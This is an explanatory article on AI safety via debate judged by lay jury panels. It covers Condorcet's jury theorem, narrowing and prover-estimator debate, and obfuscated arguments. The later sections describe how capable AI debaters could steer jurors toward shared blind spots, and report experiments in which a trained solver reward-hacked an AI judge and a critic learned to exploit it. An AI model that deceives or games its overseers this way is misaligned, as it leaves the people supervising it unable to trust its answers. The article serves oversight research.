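# When lay juries judging persuasive AI debaters do worse than a coin flip

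## Lay panels, AI debates and the one-half line

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person who knows far less about the question than they do, picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train and supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Experiments have mostly used one judge at a time, but a panel of ordinary citizens could vote instead. A result from eighteenth-century probability theory implies that the panel will be more reliable than any one juror if the debate leaves each juror right more than half the time, and less reliable if it leaves each juror right less than half the time.

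### How a debate runs

In the game that Irving and colleagues described, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person reads the exchange and picks a winner. Only winning counts, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska side says the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this at the start and did not have to work through every consideration about either place, because each side gains by raising the one that hurts its opponent most. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they leave for experiments to settle in each setting.

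Experimenters usually make one change to the debate setup, assigning each debater an answer to defend. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

1. The researchers take a question whose answer they know and pair the correct answer with a tempting wrong one.
2. They assign one answer to each debater, which has to defend it to the end.
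3. For a fixed number of rounds, each debater reads what both sides wrote in earlier rounds and writes its next argument.
4. A judge who lacks the debaters' knowledge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from the text. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used judges without expertise in the field and did not hide a text from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known science and technology, one true and one false in each pair, and had two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 argue over them. Both teams had the debaters write at the same time,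 because a judge may favour whoever speaks last.

Judges had a more active role in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). They could question the debaters, stated after each round how probable they found each answer, and decided when to stop, with a small deduction from their score for each extra round. A citizen on a large panel would more likely get a finished transcript, so Khan's and Carro's formats are closer models.

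To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one of the two answers, and the judge may question it before choosing. This consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the right answer. It may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that judges in both procedures read about the same amount.

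Consultants argue for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the other half. If judges choose correctly in a share a of the first group and a share b of the second, their accuracy in consultancy is (a + b)/2. A judge who believes every consultant has a = 1 and b = 0, and so scores exactly 50%. Average accuracy falls below that only if consultants are more convincing when they argue for falsehoods.

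Michael and colleagues built consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. Michael and colleagues note that an AI adviser in ordinary use may well be right more than half the time. Beating consultancy therefore does not show that a procedure would beat an ordinary, mostly honest adviser.

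### Why lay judges, and why a panel of them

Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how much help a person needs to supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, can't be performed by hand, but anyone can recognise success. Tasks at the next level have answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice alone. Irving and colleagues propose debate for these tasks because the opposing system can find the flaw and show it to the judge.

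*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains why developers need human judges even when AI systems know more. The paper starts from the aim that AI systems should reliably do what people want. Nobody can write down what people want as a set of simple rules, and people's values are hard to separate from facts about the world, so developers have to ask people to judge particular cases and train on the replies. Those replies suffer from bias, missing knowledge and limited time. Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies, improving the judgment of someone willing to correct a bias once it is pointed out and worsening that of someone who enjoys hearing it confirmed. They call this an intuition, and it concerns a single judge rather than a panel's vote.

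Pooling several judges is an obvious remedy for individual quirks. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as open problems whether it helps to combine ratings from several people who know less than the model, to weight the ratings by confidence, or to let the raters talk first. Carro and colleagues tried versions of all three. They combined judges' separate answers into majority votes and confidence-weighted votes. In another condition, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. The participants were English speakers from an online recruitment platform, chosen so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. They were lay people, but not a representative sample of any public.

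A panel is also attractive for contested questions because its members can be chosen to represent the public. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, observe that the people who rate AI outputs are typically a convenience sample, with some groups over-represented and others scarce. They used sortition, which selects a panel by lot under demographic quotas, to draw 145 people from an existing pool of raters. The panel's ethnicity, religion, age, education and other traits roughly matched those of American adults, and the researchers liken it to a democratic jury. Models trained only on the panel's preferences came closer to a set of principles from a representative American panel than models trained on the whole pool did. This is evidence about whose values a model picks up, not about whether such a panel would choose the correct answer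 to a hard factual question.

Governments already use panels of this kind, called citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected citizens deliberate on a policy question and take a position. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) cites the Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018, in which 100 citizens dealt with abortion, ageing and climate change, leading to a national referendum on abortion. The OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies worldwide by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, which advocates them.

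*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* takes a standard for good assemblies from the political scientist James Fishkin: an assembly's decision should approximate what the entire population would decide after deliberating. A panel that meets this standard reproduces the public's mistakes as well as its values. If most citizens would believe the wrong side after a particular AI debate, a fair and representative panel will probably vote for the wrong side too.

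### Condorcet's theorem and its reversal

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. In the simple form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, it makes two assumptions about the voters:

- **Independence:** whether one juror votes correctly gives no information about whether another does.
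- **Equal accuracy:** every juror has the same probability p of voting correctly.

For a panel with an odd number n of jurors, the probability of a correct majority is then

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k jurors out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly k jurors are right, and the sum covers every possible majority. If three jurors are each right 45% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.45³, or about 9%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.45² × 0.55, or about 33%. The majority is therefore right 42.5% of the time, slightly less often than a single juror.

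Condorcet assumed that each juror's probability of being right, p, exceeds one half, and concluded that the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows, approaching certainty. By the same formula, if p is below one half, the majority becomes less reliable as the panel grows, and its chance of being right approaches zero.

| Jurors on the panel | Panel correct if p = 0.45 | Panel correct if p = 0.55 |
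|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 11 | 37% | 63% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The law of large numbers explains the pattern. As a panel grows, the share of correct votes tends to get closer to p. If p is 0.45, about 45% of a very large panel will vote correctly, so the majority will be wrong.

The turning point at exactly one half also follows from a small calculation. Add two jurors to a panel of 2m + 1. They can change the verdict only if the existing panel split by a single vote. They rescue a wrong verdict when both vote correctly, and they spoil a right one when both vote wrongly. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the change in the panel's accuracy:

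C(2m + 1, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) · (2p − 1).

The factors before the last bracket are positive unless jurors are always right or always wrong, so the sign of 2p − 1 determines whether adding two jurors makes the panel more or less accurate. When p is below one half, every added pair makes it less accurate, so the best panel is a single juror.

Panel size matters less when p is near one half than the table may suggest. A panel needs about 270 jurors to be right 95% of the time when p is 0.55, and about 6,800 when p is 0.51. At p = 0.49, a panel of 101 is still right about 42% of the time. An assembly the size of the Irish one is mainly at risk on questions where jurors' accuracy falls several points below one half. Such a panel is right about five times in six at p = 0.55, but only about one time in six at p = 0.45, and a small experiment could easily miss that difference in p.

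Jurors who read the same debate do not look independent. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains, shared evidence still correlates their votes, because an argument that misleads one juror is likely to mislead the next. A common fix is to hold the shared evidence constant, so that p is the share of the juror population that would answer a given question correctly after reading a given debate. If the organisers draw jurors at random from a large population and the jurors vote without conferring, both assumptions hold to a good approximation, even though some jurors are sharper than others.

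Discussion among jurors makes their votes dependent again. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, reports Philip Boland's result about voters who sometimes follow an opinion leader instead of their own judgement. Large panels still approach certainty only if the probability of following stays below 1 − 1/(2p). At p = 0.55 that limit is about 9%, so the guarantee fails if the others follow one influential juror one time in ten.

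With two possible answers, guessing is right 50% of the time, so "below chance" and "below one half" mean the same thing. With more answers, chance is lower than one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite a generalisation by List and Goodin, in which a large group finds the truth as long as each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any single wrong one. Suppose there are four answers, so guessing is right 25% of the time. If 40% of jurors choose correctly and 20% choose each of the others, a large panel's most popular answer will almost surely be right, although most jurors are wrong. If 40% choose correctly but 50% choose the same wrong answer, the panel gets it wrong even though its jurors are well above chance.

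The line has meaning only where one of the answers is correct.

A juror who learned nothing from a debate could still score 50% by tossing a coin. Accuracy falls below that only if something draws most jurors to the same wrong answer. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes this kind of systematic error from random noise in human judgement. Repeating a question averages out the noise but not the systematic error, which a supervisor can avoid only by asking different questions.

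Researchers disagree about whether AI debaters cause lay jurors to make errors of that kind. Optimists think debate keeps jurors' accuracy above one half, because the debater with the true answer can expose the other's falsehoods and so has the easier job. Others think a sufficiently capable debater can push accuracy below one half by exploiting jurors' biases and making false arguments that jurors cannot check. A third view is that average accuracy is the wrong measure, because the same jurors may be well above one half on most questions and well below it on some.

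## The view that debate keeps lay jurors above one half

Irving and colleagues expect the debater with the true answer to win because a lie is harder to keep up. A false answer, unlike a true one, conflicts with some of the surrounding facts, so its defender has to explain the conflicts away, often with further falsehoods. The opponent needs to expose only one of these falsehoods.

Irving and colleagues tried debate with a photograph of a cat or a dog. Two players could see the picture, but the judge could see only the one pixel that each player was allowed to reveal. Suppose the honest player says that a small, thin rectangle marks the cat's green eye, and the liar, defending "dog", calls it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They argue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the honest player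 then reveals. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult when the players knew the game, but they ran no formal trial.

If lies usually lose, a system trained by debating copies of itself is rewarded for honesty. Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Their debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters who force one side to lie are testing whether honesty is the best strategy, which it is if the honest side beats every liar. The argument assumes that the debaters are about equally strong, which copies of one system are.

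Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment with software in place of people, in which the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest program and a lying one each named a digit, then took turns choosing pixels, which they could not misreport. The honest program beat every possible lie on 88.9% of the images. That fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance.

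### Narrowing a question to one step

A full justification for an answer may contain thousands of points and counterpoints, too many for any juror to review. A debate follows only one line of argument through them. At each turn, the debaters pick the part of the other side's case they think is wrong and stop disputing the rest.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. In a small version, one debater, Alice, says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The rules require her to say how many of the 26 are in each half of the range, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half he disputes.

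| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 26 | 15 up to 50, then 11 | 51 to 100 |
| 51 to 100 | 11 | 6 up to 75, then 5 | 76 to 100 |
| 76 to 100 | 5 | 2 up to 88, then 3 | 89 to 100 |
| 89 to 100 | 3 | 2 up to 94, then 1 | 89 to 94 |
| 89 to 94 | 2 | 2 up to 91, then 0 | 89 to 91 |
| 89 to 91 | 2 | 1 up to 90, then 1 | 91 |

Alice's counts have to add up to her total, so she must count an extra number as prime somewhere, and she ends up claiming that 91 is prime. Jurors who didn't know whether the answer was 25 or 26 now have to check some additions and decide whether that claim is true. 91 looks prime, but Bob says that it is 7 × 13, and anyone can multiply that out. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion would take about thirty steps.

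Most disputes do not divide so neatly, but *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process for a large change to a computer program. The reviewing debater says one function returns a wrong value. The debater who wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the reviewer challenges a single call to a software library. The code's author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version, which a judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

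Strong mathematical results support this view. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can only do quick checks could, with perfect debaters, settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that the judge needs to inspect very few bits of the transcript, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Both proofs assume an unbiased judge. The first also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. When that power is realistically limited, a liar can sometimes build an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

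### What jurors have to get right

On this view, jurors can start out badly wrong as long as more than half of them decide the final step correctly after hearing both sides. By the majority formula, a panel is then more likely to be right than a single juror. Suppose that only 30% of jurors favour the true answer at first, but 60% get the final step right. A panel of 101 would almost certainly choose the wrong answer if it voted at the start, but would be right about 98% of the time if it voted on the final step.

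In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) define a working debate as one that accepts a true claim with a probability above one half and a false claim with a probability below one half, whatever the dishonest debater does. Organisers can then repeat the debate and take the majority outcome. For human judges whose answers vary at random, they prove that the probability of acceptance is at least 3/5 for a true claim and at most 2/5 for a false one, so a single run is right at least 60% of the time. If runs replace jurors in Condorcet's formula, a majority of about 65 independent runs is right 95% of the time, and a majority of about 130 is right 99% of the time.

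In the theorem, human judgement is the standard of correctness. In the paper's example, an AI reviewing studies on caffeine and learning leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If its opponent objects, human raters vote, and the AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. The raters cannot be collectively mistaken, because the procedure only measures what they think. This suits questions of judgement better than questions of fact. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result can be extended to cases where human answers are wrong on some questions.

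A newer procedure gives a guarantee for each question separately, which is closer to what a panel needs than a good average. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick one of her supposedly supporting papers at random, without knowing where the lie is, and have at least a one-in-four chance of hitting a false report. With sixteen such picks, he would catch her about 99% of the time. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false report could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore make her lose for relying on such a fragile argument, even if it is true.

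Li and colleagues assume that the human verdict on each sampled paper is correct. Lay jurors' verdicts would often be wrong, and one wrong verdict could make an honest Alice lose. To pass sixteen checks 95% of the time, she needs each verdict to be right about 99.7% of the time. Jurors who are right more than half the time are enough in principle, but if each is right 60% of the time, every check needs a panel of nearly 200.

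Jurors who vote on the original question, as they do in most experiments, must also let the final step decide their vote. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may still go with a moving argument after the opponent has exposed it as misleading, and they suggest explicit instructions against this. The margin for such lapses is small. If 60% of jurors decide the final step correctly but a fifth of those still vote for the wrong answer out of habit, only 48% vote correctly, assuming that everyone who got the final step wrong also votes for the wrong answer.

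### When truth wins in a formal model

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, used a deliberately simple model to examine the claim that honesty wins. The world is a list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater reveals one feature per round. Debaters don't lie about features, since the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it, so they can mislead only by choosing what to reveal. The judge starts with accurate expectations about how likely each feature is, updates them correctly, and listens for a fixed number of rounds.

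Truth-telling wins in this model if the debate has at least as many rounds as the question has relevant features. Suppose a building is safe only if three conditions hold, and the debate has three rounds. The honest debater can reveal whether each condition holds, whatever the other side talks about. The judge then knows the answer, so a debater gains nothing by defending a wrong answer.

Suppose a building is safe only if it meets five conditions, each as likely to hold as not, and a debate about its safety has three rounds. All five conditions hold, but the honest debater has time to reveal only three, while the opponent lists irrelevant facts. Two conditions remain unknown, so the judge correctly calculates a 25% probability (½ × ½) that the building is safe, and wrongly concludes that it is unsafe. A panel of such judges would unanimously reach the same wrong answer. Kovařík and Carey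 call questions like this unfair, because one side needs a more complex case than the other. They prove that even one condition more than the debate has time to reveal can leave the judge as wrong as possible, if the judge considered each condition very unlikely beforehand.

Narrowing would fix this example. If the honest debater could say "all five conditions hold" and the opponent had to name one that fails, the judge would need to check only that one. Debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model cannot make such general claims, and the paper lists allowing them as one of the most promising additions. It leaves biased judges to later work, so it covers little of what happens when lay people weigh the evidence badly.

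### Why ordinary people might beat chance

Narrowing reduces the dispute to a small question, but it doesn't show that most jurors will answer it correctly. To argue that they will, the optimistic view can draw on writers who defend democracy by arguing that majorities tend to be right. According to the review *Epistemic Democracy and Sortition* (2014), the political theorist Hélène Landemore assumes in *Democratic Reason* that citizens decide in good faith and with, on average, better-than-random intelligence. In *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy*, Goodin and Spiekermann (2018) propose new interpretations of voters' competence and independence that let the jury theorems apply to more real votes.

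Guessing already gives 50%, so any information that favors the right answer, even weakly, raises a juror's accuracy above one half. Some information is misleading, but most of what people know about everyday matters is roughly true, or they would have trouble getting through the day. On a question such as which version of a library a computer runs, it is hard to see what would mislead most jurors if they can look at the screen.

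A large panel can be accurate even when each juror is only slightly better than chance. In an earlier article, Goodin and Spiekermann examine how much more accurate the members of a small, informed group would have to be to make up for having fewer votes. A single expert would need 84% accuracy to match the majority vote of 101 jurors who are each 55% accurate.

Votes alone cannot show that jurors do better than chance. Goodin and David Estlund point out in *The Persuasiveness of Democratic Majorities* (2004) that the size of a large majority is consistent with two levels of voter competence. If 60% of a big panel choose one answer, either about 60% of jurors are right or about 40% are, and showing that it is the higher figure takes evidence other than the count.

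The view also has to hold for the questions that debaters put to jurors. People may be right about most questions they meet in ordinary life but wrong about many of those at the end of a debate, because the debaters choose them. UK AISI makes this point about its own proposal for coping with human error, which assumes that people are wrong on only a small fraction of questions. If trained debaters steer towards unusual questions, most of the questions jurors see could fall within that small fraction.

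### What would count against the view

The most direct test would be to show lay people the final steps of many debates, with both sides' arguments, and count how many judge each step correctly. If most people were wrong on a substantial share of these steps, repeating or pooling their judgements would make errors on those steps more likely. It would also count against the view if the honest side won less often as two equally matched debaters both became more skilled, since that would mean skill helps a liar more than an honest opponent.

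Researchers can detect other warning signs without knowing the right answer. Irving and colleagues say that debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end. Researchers can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion throughout the debate. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the debaters' speaking order. If that has a large effect on who wins, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

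A panel stuck at 50% would count less against this view than one that scored lower, because it has learned nothing but has not been misled. Irving and colleagues regard honest ignorance as acceptable and successful lies as potentially disastrous. The argument doesn't cover a strong liar beating a weak honest debater, because it assumes evenly matched debaters, although such a result would matter a good deal to anyone running a real panel. Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy, as the view would predict. Those averages don't prove the view, because nearly every judge could still have been wrong on some questions.

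## The view that capable debaters can push jurors below one half

The optimistic argument depends on most jurors deciding the last step of a debate correctly. But the debaters choose that step, and training that rewards winning also rewards steering towards steps that most jurors get wrong. On this view, more capable debaters are better at finding these steps, so jurors' accuracy in ordinary tests is a poor guide to their accuracy against a capable liar.

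Supporters of debate raised this worry themselves. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies. If so, there may be a threshold of judging ability below which a debater's best strategy is to win with convincing falsehoods. In 2019 nobody knew which side of the threshold people were on, and Irving and Askell warned that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so the paper proposes experiments in which people act as both debaters and the judge.

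In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, two debaters argued in front of a layperson about whether two classes of computing problems are probably equal. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater did not know this and never corrected the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell fixed the problem in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout. One trial is little evidence of how often this happens, but jurors who only read a finished transcript cannot ask questions, so a misunderstanding that most of them share could decide the vote.

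### Errors that a debater can look for

A majority vote cancels most random errors, such as misreading a number, but not an error that most jurors share. A debater can also learn to exploit a shared error, since an error that helps it win one training debate will probably help it win the next.

Suppose debates on a subject can end at any of thousands of points. At 95% of these points, 80% of jurors judge correctly, but at the other 5% only 30% do. The jurors' average-case accuracy, measured on points drawn at random, is 77.5%. A liar who can steer every debate to the weak points reduces this to their worst-case accuracy of 30%, and a panel of 101 such jurors would then almost never choose the true answer.

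Narrowing a debate to one small step makes the jurors' task easier, but it can also let a liar choose a step that jurors will misjudge. Suppose an honest case rests on 100 true claims, and the liar may challenge any one of them. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being one that most jurors disbelieve, the chance that the liar finds no such claim is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The honest debater can still explain the challenged claim, as Bob did when he factored 91. The liar's advantage therefore depends on how many claims most jurors get wrong even after a good explanation. That number may be close to zero for counting primes, since every dispute ends in arithmetic. It could be much higher in subjects such as statistics or medicine, where jurors often cannot check the last step themselves.

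Experiments with unpractised debaters would not show this effect. Irving and Askell point out that honesty might win when researchers pick debaters at random, even though more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. They suggest letting debaters train against each other and keeping those who win most, but there might still be a better strategy for lying that nobody in the experiment found.

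Judges in past experiments may also have had an advantage that will shrink as models learn more. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalyses earlier work in which simple methods appeared to help people check AI answers. It finds that the evaluators knew things the models did not, which probably contributed to the good results.

Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, also argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that when a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. The analysis is theoretical, so it shows how jurors' accuracy could fall below one half but doesn't measure how often it does.

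### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Jurors can also end up on the wrong side without making a mistake. In the dispute about 91, Bob won because he could name its factors. Suppose Alice instead claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly test the number and show that it has factors, but they can't learn the factors from the test, and no known method finds them efficiently.

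Alice divides the range in which the smaller factor must lie into ten parts and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but not which. He picks a part at random, Alice divides it into ten, and so on for about 300 rounds, until they reach a single number. That number is almost certainly not the factor. The jurors divide by it, get a remainder, as Alice said they would, and conclude that she was right.

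This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit to a 2020 report by Beth Barnes. It arose unintentionally in her experiments. In the prime-number example, Bob might persuade jurors to trust the test, but an expert's reason for disbelieving a long argument is often harder to explain to a lay audience.

Jurors cannot solve the problem by distrusting every long argument, because many true answers need a long argument. Suppose jurors can't tell sound long arguments from flawed, obfuscated ones, and accept a share t of each. Their accuracy is then t on the sound arguments and 1 − t on the flawed ones, so one of the two is below one half unless t is one half. At t = 0.7, a majority of a 101-person panel would accept nearly all the sound arguments and nearly all the flawed ones.

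### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by designing prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each one is. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she has the direction right, she gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error, and if she has it wrong, she loses the same amount. The debate continues with the claim she picked, and in the last round the human verdict replaces Bob's estimates.

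In the prime example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten parts contains a factor, with a 10% chance for each. This fits his view that the number is not prime without making him guess where the factor is. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so she will probably pick a part without a factor, where Bob's figure is off by only 10 percentage points. In the next round it will probably be off by about one point, so her false claim gains her almost nothing.

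Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about the procedure:

- **An honest prover can win.** If Alice knows the answers to all her smaller claims and her argument is stable, she can earn a positive reward on average against any estimator. The stakes rise each round, so when a lying Bob finally contradicts himself or the human verdict, she gains more than she has lost.
- **A dishonest prover gains little on average.** For any strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob produces probabilities that she cannot tell from the truth, with only moderately more computing effort than hers.

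In a stable argument, small errors cannot overturn the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. For the claim that most studies show a drug works, ρ is 4 if two-thirds of them do. For a proof with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because an error in any step would ruin it. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is on the order of 1,000 debates for the drug and 100,000 for the proof. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

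If Alice has only fragile arguments for a true answer, the procedure rejects that answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail, since a developer can decline to act on an answer that nobody has established. But when a panel chooses between two answers, rejecting the true one means voting for the false one, unless the organisers let jurors return a verdict of "not established".

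The proof also defines human verdicts on the smallest claims as correct. If most jurors misjudge one of those claims, Bob does best by predicting their mistake, and the guarantee then applies to an answer based on that mistake. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the judge can still pick the wrong side on some of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the unsolved problems.

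Training also might not find the strategy that the proof shows exists for Bob. The proof constructs this strategy with a method that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could use that method in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) instead used ordinary training on two copies of a very small, one-billion-parameter language model. The copies debated questions about long reading passages, and larger AI models gave the final verdicts. The debaters either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that model size alone does not explain the failure. But their estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about what more capable debaters would learn.

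### Allowing for human error

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a research plan from UK AISI, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate conditions. Geoffrey Irving, writing for UK AISI in May 2025, proposed a way to handle human input that is sometimes systematically wrong. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob chooses a set of questions where he may replace the human verdict with any answer. The set may cover at most a small share ε of all questions, where ε is the largest share that the designers believe people get wrong.

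Nobody needs to tell Bob in advance where people go wrong. If a false statement survives only because of certain human mistakes, he can put the questions people got wrong in his set and correct them. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors on any set of that size. To stop Bob from overruling too much, the organisers ask a frozen copy of him randomly drawn questions and count how many he would reject.

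True statements can lose under this rule. Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, noted that the human judgements relevant to a particular statement might be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Bob could then overrule every one of them and defeat the statement.

The proposal also needs the error limit to hold for the questions that come up in debates. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and trained debaters draw all of theirs from an unusual 2%, people could be wrong on as many as half of the questions they see. UK AISI notes that developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but the error rate on those questions is still an assumption. When Wei Dai asked how anyone could check it without knowing the right answers, Irving suggested having larger teams with more expertise and time answer some of the questions again. He also suggested raising ε until the system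 stops making progress and then lowering it a little, which he admitted was not ideal.

Voudouris proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy. They help when jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but if jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it, which is a reason to make juries diverse. Suppose that after a debate, people from one background are right 30% of the time and people from another are right 80% of the time. A panel of 101 from the first group would almost certainly be wrong. If the organisers draw jurors equally from both groups, average accuracy is 55% and the panel is right about 84% of the time. Diversity does not correct errors that both groups make, and debaters who train against mixed panels would have a strong incentive to look for those errors.

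### What training did to an AI judge

Researchers can test the prediction that debaters will learn to exploit a judge by training them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable votes became the solver's reward. The judge stayed the same throughout, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and was rewarded with the remaining share of the votes.

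Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers peaked and then fell, a pattern researchers call reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a solver trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the solver fooled it sooner, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critic made up for this.

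These results favour debate over a single unopposed adviser, but they also support the pessimistic view, because the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit on critiques, the critic won on almost every problem. A judge who always sides with the critic is right only when the solution is wrong. A little under two-thirds of the solver's answers were correct at the start of training, so such a judge would then have been right only a little over a third of the time. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room for real objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them.

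In a blog post with the same title as the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that even the shorter critiques mixed specific mistakes with superficial attempts to sway the judge. They suspect that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. In their experiment, debate prevented this for the solver, but only after they had restrained the critic. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate while exploitation of the judge got worse. One key difference is that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

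Results from AI judges are weak evidence about how lay people would judge. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did better than AI judges under every procedure they tried. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people were right 70.1% of the time and ordinary AI judges 69.8%, but AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5%. Even judges with equal scores may make different errors, and a debater exploits particular errors. The judge in the mathematics experiment could also solve about two-thirds of the problems alone, which few lay people could do. Its eight votes all came from one model with the same blind spots, so they were more like one juror voting eight times than a panel of eight. The judge also could not learn from being fooled, as people sometimes do.

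Brown-Cohen and Kenton used an AI judge partly because people are far too slow to supply verdicts for modern training, where a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, or pieces of text. For the same reason, debaters who appear before a lay panel will probably have trained mostly against AI judges. What they learned might fail on people, or it might also work on them, since AI judges learn from human writing and ratings. To find out, researchers would have to train debaters against an AI judge for a long time and then measure how lay jurors vote on each question.

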